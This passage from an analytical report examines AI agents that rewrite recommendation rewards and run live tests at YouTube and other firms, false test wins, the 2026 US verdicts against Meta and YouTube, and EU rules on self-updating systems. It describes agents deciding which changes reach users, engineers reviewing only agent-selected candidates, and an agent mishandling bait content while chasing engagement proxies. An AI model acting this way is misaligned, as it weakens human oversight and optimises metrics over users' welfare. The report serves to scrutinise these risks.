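| Music mix left playing | 12 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Short documentary | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

A model trained on the old reward would favour the mix, and one trained on the new reward would favour the documentary. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a change to the reward matters more than an ordinary technical improvement. Changing the reward gives the model a different objective, while a better optimiser only helps it pursue the existing one.

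In live tests, the agent-written reward raised the metric for the part of YouTube under test by 0.17 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.22) and the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 percent (0.02 to 0.08). In a separate project, the system adjusted four existing settings in the reward, using only live results. Within two weeks it found values that raised the two metrics by 0.21 and 0.05 percent, respectively. Engineers had spent several months looking for settings that would improve both and had failed.

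These gains are small, as most gains in a mature system are. Compared with six months of launches that engineers had made by hand, the agents' improvements on average beat 73 percent on the surface-level metric and 64 percent on the YouTube-wide one. A change to one part of YouTube would normally have a smaller effect across the whole site. Some of the surface-level gain may also be viewing that moved from elsewhere on YouTube. One architecture change raised the surface-level metric by 0.12 percent with no detectable gain across the site.

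### Do the agents serve satisfaction better?

Google's engineers argue that agents can pursue long-term satisfaction better than people working by hand. The reward could include about 100 signals and combinations, such as watch time, survey answers and whether people come back. Engineers can spend months on an unpromising group of these, while agents can try many more. The rewards they propose must also do well on delayed live metrics, which should remove those that only look good on stored data. The new factor N fits this argument because it apparently discounts viewing that a simple count of minutes would include. Adding it resembles the 2012 decision to stop treating every click as a success.

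The argument depends on what the live metrics measure, but the paper does not disclose their names. It also uses "satisfaction" and "engagement" almost interchangeably. The introduction gives the goal as long-term user satisfaction, the abstract refers to "long-term user engagement", and the agent that writes rewards has instructions to find signals that predict engagement. The live feedback arrives within days or weeks, too soon to catch a reversal like the one in Facebook's test of quality terms. The results are strong evidence that agents can raise YouTube's chosen metrics, but weak evidence that viewers are more satisfied.

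The paper does not report any bias in the new recommendations or give figures on what kinds of video they favoured, so any risk of amplified bias is an inference from the design. As in the earlier model of a company choosing between versions, testing more versions would speed up the growth of any unmeasured bias correlated with the chosen metric. The new reward could have a similar effect, depending on which actions count as active engagement, which the paper does not disclose. If writing a comment counts, for example, videos that start arguments would receive a higher reward.

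A guardrail metric could limit this risk. The online agent's published instructions include one that allows an unnamed metric to rise by no more than 1 percent. That metric might be user complaints or computing time, and the paper does not disclose whether any guardrail measures the content shown. YouTube may still demote borderline videos separately, whatever reward the agents write. An undated outline by YouTube lists "responsibility signals" apart from its measures of appeal, engagement and satisfaction. But a filter for borderline videos would probably miss a gradual shift towards quarrelsome videos that are well within the rules.

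Agents may also rewrite objectives less often than this case suggests. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on three leading language models 12 hours to improve each of six recommenders. Of the 4,425 experiments the agents ran, 91.7 percent adjusted settings, changed the training procedure or combined several models, and 1.0 percent changed the objective. However, the benchmark's success metric was fixed, whereas YouTube assigns an agent specifically to the reward. At 100 experiments a week, 1 percent would still be about one new objective every week.

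### Where other companies require approval

Three other companies have described similar systems, and they differ most in how far a change can go before somebody has to approve it.

| Company | What agents do | What people approve |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Propose, train and test changes on live users | The first idea and the final metrics |
| Kuaishou | Propose, write and test changes on live users | Ideas before coding, and launches |
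| NetEase | Propose, write and test changes on stored data | Each live test and each launch |
| Meta (advertising) | Propose, train and test changes on stored data | The plan and computing budget, and in a later version every stage |

Engineers at NetEase therefore decide which changes reach real users, while an agent makes that decision at YouTube. Even so, the number of approvals is a poor guide to how carefully people consider the effects on users. According to *AgentX*, Kuaishou's system produced 374 ideas in three weeks, of which 106 passed review, 100 went into live tests and 10 qualified for launch. Nearly two-thirds of the rejected ideas failed because another experiment was already using the setting they needed. Only 1.2 percent were rejected for a weak hypothesis, a risk to a guardrail or a likely null result. Reviewers may have had such doubts more often, because each idea was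 filed under a single reason and this one came near the end of the list.

Kuaishou's system succeeded with 2.7 percent of its ideas, compared with 5.1 percent for an engineer, but made up for this by running more experiments at once, about 12 per copy compared with an engineer's 1.5. The launchable changes to the main feed added up to a 0.561 percent increase in time spent in the app.

One of those changes shows how an agent can recognise a risk to content and still handle it poorly. The agent proposed promoting videos that people shared, saved or replayed after watching. The first live test raised watch time by only 0.021 percent, and several measures of the variety of content fell slightly. The agent concluded that the change was probably also promoting bait, and added what it called quality gating:

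**Boosted signal = max(P − τ, 0)**

where P is the score for sharing, saving and replaying, and τ is a threshold. Watch time then rose by 0.071 percent, and the user-experience guardrails remained stable. But the threshold applies to the same score that bait can inflate, so a very successful piece of bait would still get the boost. The agent also tied the base score more closely to viewing time, which may penalise bait that people abandon. The account of the second test gives no figures for variety.

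Meta's agents work on the models that predict responses to advertisements. Meta (2026) reports that three engineers using its Ranking Engineer Agent prepared improvements for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up system that stops after every stage so that an engineer can approve, change or end the work. The system also breaks results down by segment, to catch changes that help on average but make predictions worse for some advertisements or users.

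These agents mainly try to make predictions more accurate, which would not reduce the skew in job advertisements if men and women do click on different ones.

### The KEEP ratchet

Faster testing also produces more false positives. Suppose a company tests 100 useless changes a week, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of looking like a significant improvement. On average, 2.5 of them will look like improvements each week, and there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. That is about 130 false positives a year, compared with six or seven for an engineering team that tests five useless changes a week.

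Zhang and colleagues call the build-up of false wins in the baseline the KEEP ratchet, after the label NetEase's AutoLR system gives to a successful change. AutoLR completed 1,586 evaluations on stored data over several months. If a change beat the current version by a set margin in a single run and breached no guardrail, AutoLR could keep it and build the next experiments on it. It did this about 70 times.

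Suppose the current version scores 0.7000 and a change must raise the score by at least 0.0010 to be kept. A useless change scores 0.7012 by chance, so the software keeps it and uses 0.7012 as the new reference. The next change is a real improvement, worth 0.0010, and scores 0.7010. The software rejects it for scoring below the reference, so the system is no better than before. If the first change was slightly harmful, the system is now worse.

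AutoLR had an optional check that raised the required margin when repeated runs of the same model gave varying scores. This check was off in the configuration that Zhang and colleagues audited, and they could not estimate how many of the 70 successes were due to luck. They recommend repeating a test before its winner becomes the baseline, and rejecting the change if nobody has measured the noise. In the example of 100 useless changes, one independent repeat of each winning test would reduce the average number of false wins from 2.5 to 0.06. Meta's later system partly does this by automatically repeating a run when the results vary too much.

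*RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested at Kuaishou that also has the problem seen at NetEase. An ordinary change becomes the new baseline if it improves the validation score at all, and only large structural changes must improve it by a minimum margin. The researchers keep separate data for one final test, which protects the reported result but not the earlier decisions about which changes to keep.

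Luck could still influence which candidates the search favours, even though YouTube's paper does not describe an automatic rule like AutoLR's. The journal lists the best offline scores first, and the offline agent starts each day from the previous day's best findings. Live tests should then remove many of the candidates that scored well by chance. The confidence interval for the agent-written reward is far enough from zero that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

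Changes that win tests by chance shift the mix of content unpredictably rather than steadily towards hostile or one-sided material, and a log that records only engagement won't show these shifts. Zhang and colleagues consider wasted experiments the more immediate danger at NetEase, because people still decide what goes live.

### What people control and what they can no longer check

People at YouTube still choose the business metrics, rank them by importance, set the guardrails and decide which parts of the system the agents may edit. They can also restore an earlier version. A typical change affects about ten lines of a roughly thousand-line model definition, so an engineer can read the change. A reward formula is also much easier to read than the learned weights behind X's ranking.

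But an engineer can't tell from reading a formula which videos it will promote among billions. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reviewing 100 experiments would have 24 minutes for each. The agents are meant to make that review unnecessary, so engineers mostly see the candidates an agent has already selected and the metrics it has collected. They may never consider a version that gained 0.16 percent instead of 0.17 but recommended fewer hostile videos, because the agent would have no reason to rank it first.

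Automation can improve some parts of the review. Gao and colleagues report that reviewers at Meta accepted the agent's proposals at a much higher rate than earlier ones, citing better statistics and clearer records of what had failed. But this better evidence is about prediction accuracy, and reviewers would need other measurements to judge what users are shown.

In 2021, Chaslot advised the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that regulators should examine what YouTube recommends rather than its code. He said the company already tells channel owners how often its algorithm has promoted them, so it could supply similar figures by channel and topic. This approach would also suit a system that agents keep rewriting, because comparing a random sample of this month's recommendations with one from a year ago takes the same effort however many times the system has changed in between.

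## The 2026 American verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In 2026, American juries found against Meta and YouTube in cases about compulsive use and harm to minors, not biased content. The cases are relevant to this report because a Los Angeles jury treated design for engagement as a possible fault of the company, and a New Mexico judge then called it a public nuisance. Neither court had to decide whether a feed was hostile, slanted or discriminatory.

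### The Los Angeles case

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M., began watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. She blamed them for depression, suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. Her case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps lawyers estimate what hundreds of similar claims are worth. *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. That left Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

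The plaintiff's lawyers argued that endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications, "like" counts, appearance filters and recommendations together made it very hard for a child to stop using the platforms. Meta replied that her troubles came from her family life, and YouTube replied that it is a video service more like television than a social network.

K.G.M.'s suit was only loosely a "design-defect case", as lawyers often call such suits, because it went to trial on negligence. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl had let the negligence claims continue but dismissed the product liability claims, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for an unreasonably dangerous design even if it took care. The jurors therefore had to decide whether each company had been careless in designing or running its service, whether it had failed to warn of the danger, and whether this was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s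 harm.

On March 25, 2026, a day after the New Mexico verdict, the jury found against both companies (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube.

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
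| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The jurors could award the punitive half of the damages only because they found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. They did not have to say which feature caused the harm, so they may have objected mainly to autoplay and notifications and thought little about ranking.

Both companies asked for a new trial or a judgment overriding the jury. The judge refused on June 9, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, or about $4.2 million every eleven minutes, so the $4.2 million at stake hardly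 affects it. The legal theory is much more important because thousands of other plaintiffs rely on a similar one.

### The product or other people's posts?

The main legal obstacle in these cases is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but not the site. The law predates personalised feeds, and its text does not mention recommendations.

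Courts have disagreed about whether recommending a post counts as publishing it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had shown Hamas material to people likely to act on it. A federal appeals court in New York held that arranging and suggesting other people's posts is part of publishing, so Section 230 protected Facebook. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without answering it.

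A year later, an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against the platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge" to her. The court reasoned that TikTok's selection of videos was the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. In February 2025, an appeals court in Virginia sided with the platform again in *M.P. v. Meta*. The daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 attack on a Black church in Charleston claimed that Facebook's engagement ranking had helped to radicalise the killer. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim because it challenged Facebook's decisions as a publisher. It added that she had not plausibly connected the killer's use of Facebook to the crime.

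Plaintiffs have done better when the feature they challenge does not depend on anybody's post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the parents of boys killed in a crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive recklessly. The court reasoned that Snap's duty to design the filter with care had nothing to do with publishing.

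The lawyers in the 2026 cases built on this distinction. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state's complaint was deliberately written to avoid suing Meta as a publisher and to target the company's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products. The court there rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024. In Los Angeles, the court instructed jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos that K.G.M. had seen.

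The distinction may not work for ranking. Suppose a girl watches 40 videos a night. With autoplay off and the same videos in the same order, she watches 25, so the other 15 are due to autoplay, whatever the videos contain. Now suppose the company leaves autoplay on but replaces engagement ranking with a chronological feed, and she again watches 25. She sees different videos, so the drop could be due to the ranking, the videos, or both. Ranking affects people only by choosing what they see, so nobody can change the ranking while keeping the videos the same.

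For this reason, judges have disagreed about which design claims Section 230 blocks. In November 2023, the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling a large group of similar lawsuits, held that it blocked claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks. Judge Kuhl, applying the same statute in a state court, let jurors hear about the endless feed. The appeals by Meta and YouTube give a higher court the chance to settle the question, at least for California's own courts.

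### What New Mexico's judge ordered and refused

New Mexico's case had two phases, according to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A jury trial under the state's Unfair Practices Act ran from February 2 to March 24, and a trial before a judge alone followed in May.

The jury heard evidence that Meta had designed its platforms to increase young people's engagement and had exposed them to material about self-harm, contrary to its public commitments. Employees and outside experts had repeatedly warned the company (JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*). The state also accused Meta of enabling adults to exploit children sexually. PPC Land reports that the jurors counted 75,000 violations at the statutory maximum of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. Much of this phase concerned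 what Meta had told the public, so the verdict is weaker evidence than the Los Angeles one that the design itself was at fault.

The second phase dealt directly with the design. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public health, and a court can order whoever causes it to pay for putting it right. The state asked for $3.7 billion, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, as Ortutay and Yu (2026) reported for the Associated Press. That was about 15 percent of the request, and it brought Meta's total in the case to $942 million.

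Biedscheid's reasoning is the closest any of these courts came to condemning engagement optimisation itself. He attributed the nuisance to Meta running the two platforms to "optimize engagement", even where this harms teenagers (MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*). He considered teenagers particularly susceptible to autoplay, infinite scrolling, "like" counts, push notifications and algorithmic recommendations, according to Prothom Alo's *Meta ordered to pay $567m in US over ‘public nuisance’ child harm*.

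The remedies are narrower than the finding. Meta must stop people under 18 from spending more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. It must also display warnings and restrict its AI chatbots. PBS points out that these measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. The court is to supervise them for five years. Meta said it would appeal.

Although Biedscheid had named recommendations among the harmful features, PPC Land reports that he granted no relief on the design of the algorithm. Meta can therefore keep ranking a teenager's feed by predicted engagement for all 90 hours the cap allows. The cap limits how much of the feed a teenager sees but does not change the mix of posts, even if that mix is hostile or lopsided.

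The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online (KANW (2026)). He was presumably referring mainly to Section 230.

### Tennessee and the settlements

Tennessee sued Meta, claiming that the company had concealed harm to young people's mental health. The case reached a jury trial but ended in a settlement in August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*).

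The testimony still helps show what the company optimised. Instagram's top data scientist told the jury that its goal is to increase teenagers' "sessions", not their total time in the app, though he admitted that time had been rising too (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). This distinction may rebut the charge that Meta maximised hours, but it is a poor answer to a charge of compulsive use. A sessions metric would favour a teenager who opens the app 40 times a day for a minute each over one who watches a single 40-minute video, and the first is arguably closer to compulsion.

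Meta also settled with 52 attorneys general on August 26, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, restrict teenagers' late-night access and limit their daily time. The $17.1 billion is about 8.5 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Kitson puts the settlement at more than $18 billion. Here too, the reported changes mainly concern how long teenagers use the apps.

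The Los Angeles cases had produced no second verdict by early November. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube before an August trial and then dropped the claims against Meta. Two more teenagers, who said that compulsive use had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, settled with all four companies, the last of them after jury selection had begun (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). Sources close to Meta told AFP that the company had settled for business reasons. Settlements do not establish whether the companies were at fault, and they keep executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, so outsiders learn less about how the companies tuned their feeds.

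### The critics on causation and free speech

Experts keep rejecting the scientific premise of the verdicts, according to Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). A Meta safety executive told a jury in Tennessee that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram, but had so far seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*).

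Causation is harder to prove for one person than for a population. If 10 in every 100 light users become depressed and 15 in every 100 heavy users do, and heavy use explains the whole difference, then only a third of the depressed heavy users would have been well otherwise. Someone picked at random from that group would probably have been depressed anyway, so a plaintiff who must show that the service more likely than not caused her depression could not win with these figures alone. K.G.M. needed evidence about her own life, such as when her symptoms began and what she was doing online at the time, and jurors can easily misjudge such evidence.

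A state does not need to identify which people were harmed, because the extra five cases per hundred burden its schools and clinics whoever they are. Tech Policy Press reports that Biedscheid found Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of the crisis; he did not need to find that they were the only cause. The privacy association IAPP compares this with the treatment of lead paint makers and polluting factories. The comparison somewhat overstates the evidence, because the toxicity of lead is far better established than the effect of a feed on mood. The feed-ranking experiments described earlier found very small effects on well-being, but they lasted only months and mostly involved adults, so they provide little evidence about a child who starts using social media at nine.

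Critics also object on free-speech grounds. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that lawyers have severely weakened Section 230 without a repeal, by relabelling editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The objection has some merit. Autoplay and endless scrolling would hook no one if nobody wanted to watch the videos, so the posts must be part of the cause. A company afraid of such verdicts might also remove lawful material that some teenagers value.

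The usual reply is that a harm can have two causes, and that the company is responsible for the one it contributed. A time limit or an autoplay switch also applies to every post, whatever opinion it expresses. The legal status of ranking is less clear. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be expression protected by the First Amendment. But the majority expressly did not decide whether this covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A feed ranked purely by predicted clicks may therefore have less protection than one that a company edits according to its values.

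The companies' two defences are also in tension. Describing a feed as other people's speech helps a platform under Section 230, while describing the selection as its own speech helps it under the First Amendment. The judges in *Anderson* treated the selection as the platform's own speech and therefore denied it Section 230 protection.

### What a claim about biased content would need

The Los Angeles jurors who found for K.G.M. were instructed to ignore what the posts contained. A plaintiff who complains of biased content cannot accept that instruction, because bias is a property of the mix of posts. Such a plaintiff therefore cannot use K.G.M.'s argument in the same form, and *M.P. v. Meta* is the closer precedent.

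Such a plaintiff would have to measure the skew against a stated baseline and show that the company's own choices produced it. It would help to have evidence that the company set a particular weight, measured the result and kept the weight anyway. Facebook's internal research on angry reactions is roughly this kind of evidence. Proof of a workable alternative would also help, such as the re-ordered feeds that reduced polarisation slightly without reducing time spent on X.

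The plaintiff would also need an injury that the law recognises. Nobody has a legal right to a politically balanced feed, and a court that ordered one would be telling a company which opinions to promote. American courts do not award damages for a small shift in someone's policy views, like the one measured on X. A claim over hostile content would be a little easier if the content led to a diagnosed illness or an assault, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the amplification caused the injury, and not the posts the victim would have seen anyway.

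Claims of group bias are by far the most promising, because discrimination law already defines the injury. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a woman sue over claims that Facebook's advertising tools and delivery algorithm had kept life insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. It held that Section 230 did not protect the company. Someone who missed out on a job or a flat because of similar bias would not need to prove addiction or illness.

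A state can also sue a company over what it told the public, as New Mexico and Tennessee both did. If a platform advertised its feed as politically neutral while its own measurements showed a slant, Section 230 would largely not apply, because the false statement would be the company's own speech. The state would still need those measurements, and it would be harder to show that a company had lied if it had never measured the political mix of its feed.

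## European rules on systems that go on learning after release

American plaintiffs have had to fit their complaints about feeds into old laws on negligence, nuisance and consumer protection. In the European Union, three newer laws written with changing software in mind apply to engagement optimisation. The AI Act sets design duties for certain risky systems, the Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to compensation, and the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce harm their services may cause.

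### Feedback loops in the AI Act

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release. Their makers must prevent biased outputs from influencing the data the systems later take in, or limit this "as far as possible", according to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must also take measures against any such feedback loop that remains. The retraining model above is a loop of this kind. The article sets no limit on the bias and specifies no baseline, whereas Meta's American settlement over housing advertisements set numerical targets.

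The phrase "continue to learn" clearly fits a model that retrains on fresh clicks. It fits the selection cycle less well, because a model with fixed weights does not learn, even if the company replaces it every month with the winner of the latest A/B test. A company that releases only fixed versions could therefore argue that the rule on feedback loops does not apply to it. It would still have a broader duty under the same article to make any high-risk system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from interaction with people.

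A system is high-risk mainly if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The employment entry includes systems for placing targeted job advertisements. Some listed systems are exempt because they do only minor or preparatory work, but this exception never applies to a system that profiles people (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter III*). Predicting which individuals will click on a job advertisement is almost certainly profiling. Meta could still argue that it intends its delivery system for advertisements in general, not for recruitment, but the fact that it already treats job advertisements as a special category in the United States would weaken that argument.

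Annex III has no entry for social feeds or video recommendations. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or people's votes, and a feed that shifts political views as a side effect of engagement optimisation is not intended for that. Article 15(4) would therefore not cover Facebook's News Feed, X's ranking or YouTube's recommendations in their ordinary use.

The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review). Systems already on the market by then are exempt from most of the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company needs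 such data to check, for example, whether a job advertisement reaches few members of an ethnic minority.

Makers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after release, partly to catch risks from continued learning (European Commission's *Recital 155*). They will have to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. In the Dutch and French cases about Facebook's job advertisements, campaigners had to discover the skew themselves. Under the new rules, a company that found such a skew would probably have to report it.

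### Why a maker stays liable after an update

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. Under it, manufacturers must pay for certain injuries caused by a defective product even if they took every care. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text applied to products released after December 9, and the old law covered only those released before that day, so neither would have covered a product released on December 9. A correction published in May 2026 changed the new directive's date to December 8.

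Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on the company's servers, and whether or not users pay for it. The maker of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, information is not a product, so nobody can use these rules to sue over the content of an e-book or a video.

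This distinction will complicate any case about a feed. The ranking model is software and the posts are information, so a platform can argue that the posts caused the harm. A claimant can reply that the software selected those posts and showed them repeatedly. American courts disagree about a similar question, and European courts have not had a chance to settle this one because the directive has yet to take effect. A claim about a chatbot avoids part of the problem because the company's own software writes the replies.

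The maker of an ordinary product can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. This defence is much weaker for software because the maker keeps what is called "manufacturer's control" for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company. During that time it remains liable for defects that come from its updates, from machine learning, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that runs a feed on its own servers therefore controls it for as long as the service runs, whereas a toaster maker usually loses control once the toaster leaves the factory.

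Courts must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether a product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. The European Parliament and Council say that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. A company therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that nobody there chose the behaviour.

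A company can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while the company controlled the product. What its own staff knew makes no difference. Researchers have published workable tests for hostility in feeds and sycophancy in chatbots, so a company that never ran one would probably lose this defence for a fault the test could have found.

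The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The company holds most of the evidence about a ranking change, but a court can order disclosure once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. It cannot exclude liability in its terms of service, and if its product is defective, it cannot reduce the compensation by blaming the people who wrote the posts.

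### Which injuries qualify

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely economic loss do not create liability by themselves.

Most of the effects measured in earlier sections therefore fall outside it. A woman who never sees an advertisement for an engineering job may lose years of higher pay, but that loss is economic and caused by discrimination. A reader who becomes more conservative or more irritated with political opponents has no qualifying injury. Someone diagnosed with depression after months of seeing posts about self-harm could bring a claim, but would still have to link the illness to a defect in the ranking.

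People can claim under other laws for losses that the directive leaves out, such as equality law for the missing job advertisement. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in some of those cases, but the European Commission withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that, by October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about bringing such rules back.

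### Late national laws and old products

A directive takes effect through national laws, and governments had until December 9, 2026 to pass them. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of December 4, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so claimants in countries that missed the deadline may have to rely on older law for a while.

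The national versions of these rules will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. A company could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable fault in a feed in Finland but not for the same fault in Germany.

A larger limit is that the 1985 law still governs products released before December 9, 2026, which presumably include the existing versions of Facebook, YouTube and X. They come under the new rules only after a "substantial modification", which makes them legally new products. Where safety rules set no other threshold, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

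- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

An update or an AI system's continuous learning can meet these conditions. A routine change to one ranking weight usually would not. Twenty such changes together might, but the definition refers to a single modification, so courts will have to decide whether to assess them together.

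### What very large platforms must do

The Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating engagement ranking itself. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, including their recommender systems, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The risks include discrimination and harm to elections, public debate, children and mental health. A hostile or slanted feed can therefore raise an issue under the Act even if no individual could sue over it.

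Platforms must make this assessment at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. Few of a large platform's experiments would meet that threshold on their own. The annual assessment is more likely to reveal gradual drift, if the company compares its feed with a much older version.

The platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed or a list of posts popular with everybody. This version does not have to be the default. The experiment on X suggests that this option may have little effect on long-time users of a ranked feed, and it does not improve the feed for people who never switch.

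### Proceedings against TikTok and Meta

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender, and said that constant new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, naming notifications and personalised recommendations as well as scrolling and autoplay (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

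A further finding against TikTok, on November 6, directly addresses a feedback loop. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission objected that the system treats repeated viewing of potentially triggering videos as "positive signs of interest" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). The objection concerns a proxy metric, since someone may watch weight-loss videos compulsively without wanting more of them. Unlike the Los Angeles jurors, the Commission could consider what the videos contained, because its case is that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk. TikTok disputes the finding.

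These three findings are preliminary. The companies can reply before the Commission decides, and a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be about $12 billion for Meta, based on its 2025 revenue. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counted the November finding as the fifth preliminary one against TikTok and complained that the company had faced no far-reaching consequences. In an earlier case, however, TikTok made a binding commitment in August 2024 to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos.

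### A fault in the twentieth update

Suppose a company releases a new professional network in the EU in January 2028 and soon has 60 million monthly users there. A ranking model orders posts and selects the audience for job advertisements. It retrains every week on clicks and comments, and the company launches an update every month. The first nineteen updates cause no trouble. The twentieth, in September 2029, gives comments more weight. Over the next two months, some users see many more political insults and posts about extreme dieting, both of which draw comments. The share of men in the audience for engineering job advertisements rises from 55 to 80 percent, although half the eligible users are women.

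| Person affected | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who never sees the engineering jobs | Feedback-loop duty applies | No claim for discrimination alone | Company must assess and reduce the risk |
| Man whose feed fills with insults | Feed is not high-risk | No qualifying injury | Company must assess and reduce the risk |
| Student with a diagnosed eating disorder | Feed is not high-risk | Possible claim | Company must assess and reduce the risk |

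Under the AI Act, nineteen harmless updates would not excuse the company, because it had to design the job advertising system from the start to limit biased feedback loops. It could argue that it had reduced the risk "as far as possible". A regulator might answer that a weekly count of men and women in each audience would have exposed the problem within days. The woman would have to seek compensation under equality law.

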